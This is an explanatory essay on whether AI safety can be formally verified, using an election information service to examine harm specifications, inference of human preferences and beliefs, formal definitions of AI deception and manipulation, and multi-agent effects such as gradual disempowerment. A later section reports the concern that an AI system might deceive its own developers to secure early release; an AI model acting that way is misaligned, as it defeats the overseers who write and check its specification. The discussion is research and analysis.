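Let O be the true classification of every state of the world as harmful or harmless, and let R be the written specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone is about whether a state is harmful before consulting R. If harmful and harmless states are equally common, it is one bit. The mutual information I(O; R) is the part of that uncertainty which R removes. Young's theorem states that if O is external to the specification, then

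I(O; R) < H(O)

In the proof sketch, O contains information that R lacks because O is external. If the two quantities were equal, R would determine O completely, which is a contradiction.

The first step is weak because the theorem assumes its conclusion through the word "external". I(O; R) can never exceed H(O), and the two are equal exactly when R determines O, so saying that O contains information missing from R is the same as saying that the inequality is strict. In the ordinary sense of "external", this assumption can be false. The electoral office sets the polling date outside the service, yet a specification can contain the exact date. The assumption is more plausible for harm, because people disagree about what counts as harm and new kinds keep appearing, but those reasons are not mathematical. Young acknowledges that critics could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

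Young also measures the ambiguity of a word by the entropy of its possible meanings. For the officials who gave a probability of 0.9 to a narrow definition of a misled voter and 0.1 to a broad one, the ambiguity is about 0.47 bits. Young conjectures that if the ambiguity is above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm.

A safety guarantee does not require an exact definition of "misled", however. Every voter who counts as misled on the narrow definition also counts on the broad one, so a proof that m, the share of voters misled, stays below 10% on the broad definition covers both. The danger is that the proof may not cover meanings nobody has thought to list.

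The same reasoning applies to what Dalrymple and colleagues call conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose the service gives four kinds of answer equally often: exact copies of the register, accurate paraphrases, misleading paraphrases and wrong dates. The first two are harmless and the last two harmful, so H(O) is one bit. A strict rule allows only exact copies, while a loose rule forbids only wrong dates.

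Each rule supplies about 0.31 bits, so both score 0.31 on Young's "safety-capability ratio", I(O; R)/H(O), where a lower score is supposed to mean a more dangerous system. But the strict rule lets no harmful answer through, while a third of the answers the loose rule allows are misleading. The ratio does not distinguish needless refusals from missed harms. Both rules satisfy the theorem, so it does not rule out conservative conditions.

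Conservative conditions are also difficult because somebody has to know that everything the rule permits is harmless. If the register is wrong, copying it exactly does harm, and if a voter can't understand its wording, refusing to rephrase it may also do harm. A conservative condition works best when everybody accepts some option as safe, and for a whole society there may be no such option.

Young (2025) moves towards conditions of this kind in a later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, repeating that any specification of harm must be incomplete and turning to safety bounds that hardware enforces whatever the software does. For example, engineers might build a machine that physically cannot send more than a certain number of messages a day. That limit would hold under any definition of a misled voter, but choosing the number would still require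 an estimate of how far each message spreads.

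## Can models of human thinking support a guarantee?

To predict m, the share of mistaken voters, a world model has to include how people read and remember what the election service tells them.

Direction 8 of ARCHES, on human cognitive models, expresses the link between minds and behaviour as an equation:

B(p) = b

Here p is what a person prefers, b is what the person says and does, and B is the process that leads from p to b. Critch and Krueger note that B depends on the person's beliefs, planning, attention, memory, language and motor control.

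The equation can be used to predict behaviour from preferences, which a world model has to do. It can also be used in reverse, to infer preferences from behaviour. This is needed whenever a specification refers to what people want, such as a rule that an AI system must not stop anyone who wants to vote from doing so.

Reading backward from b leaves too many unknowns. An observer who sees only b is like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 and has to name one of them. The numbers could be 3 and 4, or −3 and −4.

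### Opposite preferences, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same thing happens with people. They represent preferences by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and call B a planner. Suppose that, for some voter, voting has a reward of 1 and staying at home has a reward of 0.

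Rational planner, reward R: takes the action with the highest reward (1), so she votes.

Anti-rational planner, reward −R: takes the action with the lowest reward (−1), so she votes.

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so watching her for longer does not help to tell the two explanations apart. The proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what she would do in any situation. Yet an AI system that settled on the second explanation would conclude that she is better off at home.

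Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't settle what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Putting a minus sign on each hardly lengthens the program, so this test can't distinguish R from −R. It also favours some absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always votes, paired with a person who wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that any explanation people would accept is much longer, because it has to record people's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

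People still guess each other's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people rarely act to defeat their own aims, which would rule out the anti-rational planner. So inferring preferences is not hopeless, but a proof that relies on it needs such an assumption as a premise, and somebody has to choose that assumption.

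This result doesn't apply to the forward reading, since the observer in the proof can already predict the voter perfectly. A limit on how many people turn up on the wrong day would need only that reading. The election formula falls somewhere in between, because m counts beliefs, which are also hidden.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

Even if everyone accepts that people are roughly rational, the assumed B will still be a little wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much such an error can distort the reward function that an algorithm infers from behaviour. They measure the gap between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated.

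The algorithm can't guarantee a gap below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes. For a broad class of models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce almost the largest possible gap. But in the most common model of a noisy chooser, misjudging how noisy the person's choices are does not change the inferred ranking.

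An invented example shows why the discount rate matters so much. A voter values a reward tomorrow at 0.90 of the same reward today, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. The algorithm could add to its estimate of her reward function a gain of 91 for entering some situation and a loss of 100 for leaving it the next day. At a rate of 0.91 these cancel, so the new function fits her behaviour exactly as well as the old one. At her real rate, the loss is worth only 90 today, leaving a net gain of 1. If the added gain and loss are a thousand times larger, the net gain is 1,000, which could outweigh everything she really cares about.

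The theorems describe worst cases. They show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, but an algorithm may never choose it. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance might help, as long as the true one isn't excluded. Few people would object to excluding a function that gives a reward of 91,000 for entering a room. But a guarantee covers the worst case, so someone has to make the exclusions before the proof starts and justify them.

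Later work either gives the algorithm more information or sets it an easier task. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known, which is the information Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing. In simulated robot tasks, the network inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as well as those demonstrations allowed. The method requires the behaviour it is used on to resemble the behaviour it was trained on, but volunteers told by researchers to look up a polling station may not behave like voters in the last week of a campaign.

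People may also still be learning what suits them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a learner whose choices become, on average, as good as the best single choice. They find that an observer can do well by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one, but they prove that no method can reliably recover how much such a learner values each option. This is a problem for the harm measures described earlier, which need those values as well as a ranking of the options.

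A third approach suits verification better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward function consistent with several imperfect demonstrators, instead of picking one. A verifier could then require a property to hold for the whole set. The set stays small only if each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour by a limited amount, and that limit is again an assumption about B.

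### How well current models predict people

Predicting people's choices has advanced much further than inferring their preferences. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama trained to predict participants' choices in 160 psychology experiments. The training data, transcribed into text, covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Centaur reads the instructions and a participant's choices so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

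Centaur assigned an average probability of about 0.64 (a geometric mean, converted from its reported score) to the choices made by participants outside its training data. Cognitive models built for each experiment assigned 0.57, and Llama without the extra training assigned 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the comparisons. It also reproduced some of the variety among people, which matters for a criterion about a population. In one learning task, some of its simulated participants planned, some acted from habit and some mixed the two, much as the human participants had.

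Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices for the right reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of four tasks with an instruction to answer J every time. A model that followed instructions would have predicted J throughout, but Centaur still predicted the real participants' choices, and did so better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, however, so the instructions had some influence.

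Oh and Gobet (2026) partly answer this criticism in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received. Across 27 experiments, this destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so past choices alone can't explain their accuracy. Oh and Gobet trust such models for the kinds of experiment in the training data but consider them unvalidated elsewhere. An election differs greatly from a laboratory task, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came disproportionately from rich, Western, educated populations.

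Other critics tested Centaur in conditions where human limits should show. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without any proposed mechanism of thought. A verifier can use a numerical bound without knowing the mechanism behind it, but a known mechanism is one of the better reasons to expect the bound to hold in untested conditions, such as those a new AI service creates.

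*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, it predicted individuals' answers with a mean accuracy of 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. Its predictions for groups were more impressive. In experiments outside its training data, it got the direction of an effect right 90.5% of the time, and its estimates of effect size were off by an average of 0.224 standard deviations, against at least 1.254 for the general-purpose models. Still, psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, so Chiron's average error is about as large as a small effect.

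Digital twins, which are simulations of particular people built from their earlier answers, can score well on accuracy but still predict differences between people poorly. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a set of twins that reached an accuracy of 0.717 on individuals, or 87.7% of the human ceiling. On new material, twins' answers correlated at only about 0.20 with those of their human originals, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The answers also drifted towards the population average. Such a twin may help to estimate how many voters an answer will confuse, but it is little help in predicting which ones.

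### Why average accuracy is not a bound

All these scores are averages over test cases, but the proof has to hold for whatever the service does. Suppose the service could phrase an answer in 1,000 ways, of which 999 confuse 1% of readers and one confuses 30%. A model of readers that predicts 1% for every phrasing is wrong by only 0.029 percentage points on average, which would be an excellent result in psychology research. But if the service sends the bad phrasing to every voter, m reaches 30%.

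The service might do this without intent to deceive. If its developers train it to keep users engaged, and the confusing phrasing brings people back with more questions, training will favour that phrasing. Critch and Krueger also warn that anyone with a good model of human thinking can use it to manipulate people. A more accurate model would make it easier for an operator to find the one bad phrasing in a thousand.

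Testing more phrasings helps up to a point. If researchers test 3,000 phrasings chosen at random and none confuses more than 10% of readers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 phrasings would confuse that many. But this holds only for phrasings chosen at random, and the service does not choose its phrasings that way. A predictive model is more useful for finding counterexamples. Engineers can use it to pick the answers most likely to confuse people, try those on real readers and remove the ones that do confuse them. This search can show that the service is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe.

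### Cognitive models inside verification tools

Some researchers have written models of the mind in a form that a verifier can check exhaustively. Many of these models use ACT-R, a theory of cognition implemented as software, which combines a memory for facts with rules that act on them. A timed automaton, which is a diagram of states with clocks attached, can represent such a model and allows each step to happen only within set time limits.

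For example, an automaton might model a driver taking over from a self-driving car as looking up after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and braking 0.3 to 1 second later. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to brake and must stop 2 metres short of a lorry. A driver with the average delay of 1.65 seconds needs 16.5 + 10 + 2 = 28.5 metres, while the slowest driver the automaton allows takes 2.5 seconds and needs 37 metres. If the lorry is 30 metres away, the verifier rejects the handover because the slowest driver would not stop in time, even though the average driver would. The model does not cover a driver who has fallen asleep.

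Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski translated ACT-R models into timed automata in 2019. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made it possible to check the models automatically for deadlocks, wrongly implemented rules and impossible timings. The paper describes the models as non-trivial but doesn't give their sizes.

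Ganeriwala and colleagues themselves want a method that works for more than one theory. They start from the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of the parts that ACT-R, a rival system called Soar and other theories share. They built three toy models in both ACT-R and Soar:

- A creature that is hungry, thirsty or both eats first and then drinks. Its needs have only four possible combinations.
- A person memorises sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" and later has to recognise them. The more facts share a person or a place, the longer recognition takes.
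- A solver has to measure out 2 litres with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. In whole litres, the jugs have 4 × 6 = 24 possible combinations of contents.

The paper's abstract mentions automated analysis with nuXmv, a tool that checks whether a state machine satisfies a property. According to the analysis section, however, no automated verification was run, so the paper proves nothing about any of the three models. The models were translated by hand into a form nuXmv can read, a process the paper describes as tedious and error-prone. The translation also leaves out learning and the random element in ACT-R's memory. Both would help determine whether a voter who reads the polling date on Monday still remembers it on Thursday.

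Even a completed check would establish less than the election formula requires. The plan is to check that a model finishes its task and that it always stops. This is useful because the ACT-R version of the jug solver can get stuck in a loop. But proving that a simulated voter always finds the polling station would not show that real voters do.

### Leaving people's behaviour open

Alternatively, a nondeterministic world model specifies only a range of things people might do, so nobody has to explain how they think.

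Start with a model that makes a definite claim. Each voter has a 0.02 probability of being mistaken, independently of every other voter. To keep the example simple, m is measured once, at the end of the eight weeks. For N voters, a standard inequality gives

P(m ≥ 0.10) ≤ e^(−0.084N)

With 100 voters, this is about 0.0002, below the permitted 0.001. With 1,000 voters, it is less than one in 10³⁶. In a national electorate, the limit is practically certain to hold.

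Suppose that nobody can justify the figure of 0.02, and the evidence only shows that the rate is between 0 and 0.15. The proof has to cover 0.15, and at that rate about 15% of a large electorate is mistaken. The verifier returns NO, with 0.15 as the counterexample. The service may be safe, but nobody can prove it from this model.

An analyst could try to save the proof by assigning probabilities to the rates, but the result would then depend on a judgement about rates that the evidence did not settle. If the analyst treats every rate from 0 to 0.15 as equally likely, the chance of a breach is about one in three, so the service still fails. If the analyst puts nearly all the probability near 0.02, the service passes.

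The proof needs only an upper bound on each voter's error rate. In an electorate of 50 million, the limit holds if every rate is at most 0.09, even if the rates differ, as long as the errors are independent. This is far less than Centaur or Chiron tries to provide, because nobody has to predict what any individual will do. But the bound has to hold for every answer the service might give.

Engineers could make that feasible by restricting the answers. Suppose the service can describe polling arrangements only in 20 fixed sentences, with the date and address filled in from the register, and each voter reads one of them. Researchers show each sentence to 2,000 randomly chosen voters, and at most 60 of them, or 3%, misunderstand it. If the true rate for a sentence were 6% or more, a result that good would occur less than once in a million tests. The tests would then give good support for a ceiling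 of 0.06 for all 20 sentences, without any theory of attention or memory.

The drawback is that the service can't rephrase anything for a confused voter. The ceiling also depends on people reading as carefully during the campaign as they did in the test. It covers only what they take from the sentences themselves, so it doesn't cover a voter who reads the right date and then hears the wrong one from a neighbour.

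## Can people's beliefs be inferred well enough to write rules about deception?

Deceiving someone means leaving them with a false belief, so a rule against deception has to mention what people believe. A rule about wording alone would miss true statements that mislead, such as telling a voter that most polling stations close at eight when their own closes at six. It would also flag false statements that mislead no one, such as giving the wrong election date to a voter who knows the right one.

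Informed consent also depends on beliefs. A log can record that a user clicked "I agree", but whether the click amounts to consent depends on what the user thought the terms were, which no sensor measures. The beliefs that determine m, the share of mistaken voters, are at least simple, because the official register has the right answer to each.

### Working back from an action to a belief

The usual mathematical tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of someone who acts on incomplete information. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a POMDP as having states of the world, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, goals that determine the rewards, observations that depend on the state, and a discount on later rewards. The person never sees the state directly, so they hold a belief, which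 is a probability for each possible state, and update it after each observation. They choose the action that seems best given that belief.

The model predicts people's actions from their beliefs and desires. For example, it predicts that a voter who wants to vote and is nearly sure that polling day is Friday will stay at home on Thursday. An observer can invert the model by starting from the action and asking which combinations of belief and desire would have made it likely.

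Critch and Krueger's example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy can be worked through with illustrative numbers. Before seeing the prescription, an intern is 90% sure that the doctor knows about the allergy. A doctor who knows would prescribe penicillin with probability 0.01, and one who doesn't would prescribe it with probability 0.8.

Knows and prescribes: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

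Doesn't know and prescribes: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

Probability that the doctor knows: 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.08) ≈ 0.10

One prescription has lowered the intern's probability that the doctor knows about the allergy from 90% to 10%. The drop depends mostly on the 0.01, which rests on an assumption about desires, that doctors don't want to hurt patients. It also assumes that a doctor who knows would hardly ever have a good reason to prescribe the drug. If new tests often show that such allergies have gone, the 0.01 might be 0.2, and the probability that the doctor knows would be about 69%. The intern in the original example asks the doctor, which is sensible at either probability.

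Inferring m from turnout is harder. Suppose 43% of voters stay at home, and everyone who has the wrong date or place misses the vote. If 40% of the well-informed voters also stay at home, then

m = (0.43 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.05

and the service is within its limit. If the figure for well-informed voters is 36%, m is about 0.11 and the service is in breach. The verdict depends on how many people didn't want to vote, and, as with preferences in general, turnout alone can't reveal that.

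### Experiments on single people

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed POMDP inversion as a model of how people infer each other's mental states. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested the model with short animations. In one, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he had wanted Mexican food and falsely believed that the Mexican truck was round the corner.

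Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version of the model that assumed the student already knew where every truck was could not predict the belief ratings at all. But a crude rule based on the student's walking direction, with weights fitted to the data, did about as well on beliefs (0.77), though much worse on desires.

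Because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs, the experiment shows that the model agrees with human observers, not that the observers are right about real people. The researchers also left out five other scenarios in which the path wasn't one a rational walker would take, whereas a count of misled voters must include people who behave oddly.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred people's beliefs from real mistakes. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and often crashed. The algorithm assumed that they were playing sensibly for a game with different physics, and searched for the physics that best explained their moves. The physics it found made the game slower than the real one. The researchers then used the inferred beliefs to translate each player's input into the move that would have the effect the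 player expected. With this help, players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often.

That is fairly good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but nobody knows what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also found that several sets of beliefs tend to fit the same data equally well. With only one landing site, a belief that every move leads to the target could explain any move the player made. They avoided this by using nine sites and favouring beliefs close to the truth. They also had to know what the player was trying to do, whereas nobody knows which of the people at home on polling day wanted to vote.

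Newer systems use a language model for part of the inference. In the planner from *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity*, the language model estimates how likely an action would be given a goal and a belief. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of which mental variables to include, which researchers used to make by hand. It was tested on benchmark questions.

Researchers dispute whether language models track beliefs on their own. In the standard test, a story describes someone moving an object while its owner is away, and the model has to predict where the owner will look. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT models have matched young children on such stories, but it also cites a study in which performance collapsed after changes that would not alter a person's answer. A newer comparison of 41 open-weight models found that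 larger models are more sensitive to what characters know.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found components inside a model that detect any mismatch between a representation and the world, whether the representation is a belief or an out-of-date photograph. This general mechanism would be good enough for estimating m if it gave reliable answers.

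An AI system can correctly infer what someone believes and still fail to act on that knowledge. In scheduling problems from *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), Claude worked out every participant's beliefs correctly but produced the best plan given those beliefs in only 67.9% of cases. An election service could likewise recognise that a user has the wrong date and still answer only the user's question about parking.

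### Estimates for a population

None of those experiments estimated how many people in a population hold a false belief. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, came closest. They used three surveys in which a total of 1,571 American and South Korean respondents had rated false claims about health, climate change and pandemic politics. They gave language models each respondent's profile, including information about the people the respondent talks to, and asked the models to predict the respondent's answers.

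The simulated answers matched the broad pattern of the real ones and correlated modestly with them. But they overstated how closely believing a claim goes with sharing it, and whom people talk to had little effect on them. Choi and colleagues conclude that such simulations are better for studying how models differ from people than for replacing surveys. Profiles may also contain too little information to predict people's answers well, since linear models fitted to the real answers explained only 4% to 23% of the variation in belief and sharing.

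Language models did better in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), which covered 125 countries. Claude predicted what people believe about their fellow citizens' willingness to pay for climate action, with an average error of about five percentage points. This accuracy depended on giving the model real survey data on how many people were willing to pay. Even so, an error of five points could make an m of 12% look like 7%.

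A simulator can also predict individuals well but get the total wrong. If 8% of voters are mistaken, a simulator that predicts that every voter believes the right date is correct about 92% of them but estimates m as zero. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the fit to the population as a whole. *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more promising method, which converts simulated answers into a range that should contain the true population figure with a stated confidence. At the usual 95%, that range would miss the true figure one time in twenty, while the election formula allows a breach only one time in a thousand.

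A much simpler way to estimate m is to ask people when they think polling day is. If 5% of a random sample of 2,000 voters get it wrong, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, and few voters have a reason to lie about it. But a survey only measures current beliefs, so a proof about the next eight weeks needs a model of how beliefs change.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they agreed with a claim after every message from GPT-5, which was trying to change their minds. In a group of 84, 44 people barely changed their views. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then moved part of the way back. The election formula counts a breach at any moment, so a single survey at the end could miss an early peak like this.

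Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person with a small network of linked beliefs and explicit rules for updating them after each message. They compared it with a language model playing the same role. Repeating "This proposition is true" moved the language model more than real arguments did, while the belief network resisted the repetition. But the two had almost the same average error, 0.143 and 0.145, in reproducing how the beliefs of 76 real people changed on one topic. The researchers call this result a pilot signal.

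### Definitions of deception and manipulation

A limit on m covers honest mistakes as well as deception. A rule against deception alone needs a definition, and Ward and three co-authors supplied one in 2023 that is written in terms of causal diagrams with decisions and payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it as three conditions. A system S deceives a person T about a statement φ if:

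1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition treats beliefs and intentions as patterns of behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. S intends an outcome if S would have been content to do something else had that outcome been certain anyway.

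In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and its enemy wants to attack only a weak one. The enemy can see whether the army defends or retreats, but not how strong it is. A weak army gets 1 for retreating and 2 for not being attacked. Since most armies are strong, the enemy doesn't attack an army that defends. A weak army therefore defends, giving up 1 to gain 2. This meets all three conditions, because the enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, the army doesn't believe this, and the army would have retreated if it had been sure of not being attacked.

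Under this definition, the AI system's beliefs are easier to test than the person's. Engineers can run the election service twice, once with Thursday in the register and once with Friday, and see whether its answers change. They can't repeat a voter's week with a different belief to see whether the voter acts differently.

*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) discusses a definition written in epistemic logic, a formal language with operators for "believes" and, in this case, "intends". The definition fits the remark about closing times. The speaker says something true (most stations close at eight), expecting and intending the listener to infer something the speaker knows is false (that hers does). The survey objects that the formula doesn't require the deception to succeed. It represents the listener's beliefs only as the speaker imagines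 them, so it defines attempted deception.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures only the effect on the listener. Its score, belief misalignment, is the increase in distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth over the conversation, divided by the number of messages from the speaker. If a voter gives a probability of 0.5 to the true closing time of six, and a single message about other stations lowers this to 0.1, the distance grows from 0.5 to 0.9 and the score is 0.4.

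Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness, and the score had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. The listeners in those dialogues were language models, so the result leaves open whether the score can track a human listener's beliefs. A service that leaves a voter's existing mistake uncorrected scores zero, though philosophers disagree about whether that counts as deception.

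Manipulation is a broader concept than deception. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes that an AI system manipulates someone if the person responds to its output in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the output bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty belief or other mental state, or pressured them with a threat. The paper concedes that this definition may be too broad, since it could include frightening pictures of what smoking does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests looking instead for an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. On covertness, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that people can hardly consent to or resist an influence they don't notice.

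| Criterion | What it requires about the person | What it requires about the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on m | Which voters hold a false belief | Nothing |
| Belief misalignment | Beliefs before and after the conversation | Nothing |
| Deception, as in Sahbane and colleagues | A false belief that affects a decision | Its own belief and its intention |
| Attempted deception, as in the 2016 survey | Nothing | Its beliefs, including those about the listener, and its intention |
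| Manipulation, as in *Alignment of Language Agents* | How the person reached the decision | Whether it benefits |
| Informed consent | What the person understood | What it really does with the permission |

A pressured voter may have no false beliefs at all, so a service could manipulate many people without raising m.

### Checking the definitions by machine

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by testing the three conditions in every possible setting of a game. The army game has two settings, strong and weak. In their other game, the AI system sees a number from 0 to 2 and the person has to guess it. One time in ten, the system would gain more by steering the person to the wrong number. This game has six settings, because each of the three numbers can occur with or without that incentive.

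They used the program during training, letting the system adopt a new strategy only if the program found no deception. In both games the system learned the best honest strategy. Another method, which removes the system's influence on the person during training, also worked in the army game. It failed in the guessing game, because there the system could achieve something only by informing the person. Applying that method to the election service would prevent deception but make the service useless.

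The researchers warn that checking every setting may become intractable in larger problems. Thirty voters, each either right or wrong about the date, already produce more than a billion combinations. Both games also last only one step, and the person's strategy is fixed.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) took a more general approach in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* by adding beliefs to the specification language itself. They extended a logic closely related to the one used in the election formula with operators for belief, goals, intentions and trust. The extended logic can express a requirement such as "with probability at least 0.99, the voter will come to believe the right date".

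However, no algorithm can check every formula of this language, because beliefs may depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes the number of situations infinite. Huang and colleagues identified restricted versions of the language that a program can check, some of them efficiently.

The modeller must also supply each agent's expectations about the others. In one example, Alice can keep her $10 or invest it with Bob, who turns their combined $15 into $40 and then either splits it equally or keeps it all. Whether Alice should trust Bob depends on how likely she thinks he is to share. The program can calculate the consequences of that probability, but somebody has to find the probability first, which for an electorate again means surveys.

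### The same model can be used to deceive

Critch and Krueger call research on belief inference "very much" dual use. Someone with a detailed model of a person could work out what would convince that person of a given falsehood. An intern who can tell that a doctor has forgotten a patient's allergy also knows that the doctor won't notice a prescription that could trigger it. A campaign that knew which voters already suspected that polling day was Friday could send only those voters a false notice confirming it.

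They also consider a less obvious danger, which is that an AI system able to deceive only a few people might deceive its own developers and get itself released too early. The people it misled would then include those who write and check its specification.

Critch and Krueger suggest that an independent testing institution might keep precise models of people secret. It could use them to simulate how the public would react to a new system, and developers could not tune their systems to pass the test. But outside scientists couldn't check the models either. Secrecy also gives limited protection now, because GPT-5 changed people's minds in experiments by Moore and colleagues without any special model of them. Moore and colleagues want anyone who optimises persuasion with their simulator to limit the permitted strategies, keep humans involved in oversight and test for deception.

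Developers can also use the measurements to train models to deceive less. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to sell house viewings with a penalty for belief misalignment, and its misalignment score was 77.6% lower than a comparable instruction-tuned model's. Its success at the task fell from 0.52 to 0.40 after the training, so a company paid per viewing would have a reason to omit the penalty.

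The election limit needs less information than any of these methods. An electoral office can estimate m from an anonymous random sample, without a record of what any named voter believes. This protects voters from targeting, but it also prevents the service from identifying which of them to correct.

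## Can the joint behaviour of many people and AI systems be modelled and checked?

A survey measures m, the share of voters who are mistaken, on one day. How m changes after that depends on how voters, campaigns and AI services react to one another, so proving something about each of them separately does not show how m will change.

Suppose 20 AI services answer questions during the same election, and engineers have proved that each one misleads at most 1% of voters. If each misleads exactly 1%, the total share of voters misled, m, can range from 1%, when they all mislead the same people, to 20%, when they all mislead different people. At 20%, m is twice the 10% limit, even though every service stays within its own 1% limit.

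An obvious repair is to give each service a smaller limit. At 0.4% each, the total can't exceed 8%, provided the errors simply add up. But the services may also read each other's answers. If every error leads on average to half an error somewhere else, the total becomes

8% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 16%

An engineer who tested any of the services alone, with correct inputs, would still measure 0.4%.

### Gradual disempowerment

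*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Ammann and Krueger, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people's work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and a government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Governments funded by oil revenue can act more independently of their citizens.

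If AI systems take over the work, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a society can drift away from human interests even when every AI system in it meets its local specification.

Fixing a problem in one part of society can also cause harm in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. People would then have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A specification that required an adequate income for everyone would still be satisfied.

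Limits on the pace of change have a similar weakness. Suppose each public office may hand at most 5% of its remaining human decisions to AI each year. Without any office breaking the rule, the share of decisions made by people could fall to 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The more basic difficulty for verification is that the argument for these scenarios describes in words which way each influence pushes, but not how strongly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring quantities such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They don't say where the tipping points lie, so nobody yet has a threshold to put in a formula.

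### What a coordination model contains

In Direction 13 of ARCHES, Critch and Krueger ask for a mathematical theory of interactions among many people and AI systems. They start from utility theory, in which a single agent has a utility for each outcome and a belief about the state of the world, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. For a group, they add communications and norms.

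Communications are packets of information that agents exchange. Critch and Krueger think they probably need to be modelled separately from other actions, because their purpose is to change what happens inside another agent. Norms are constraints or goals for individual agents that keep the group working, much as laws and customs do among people.

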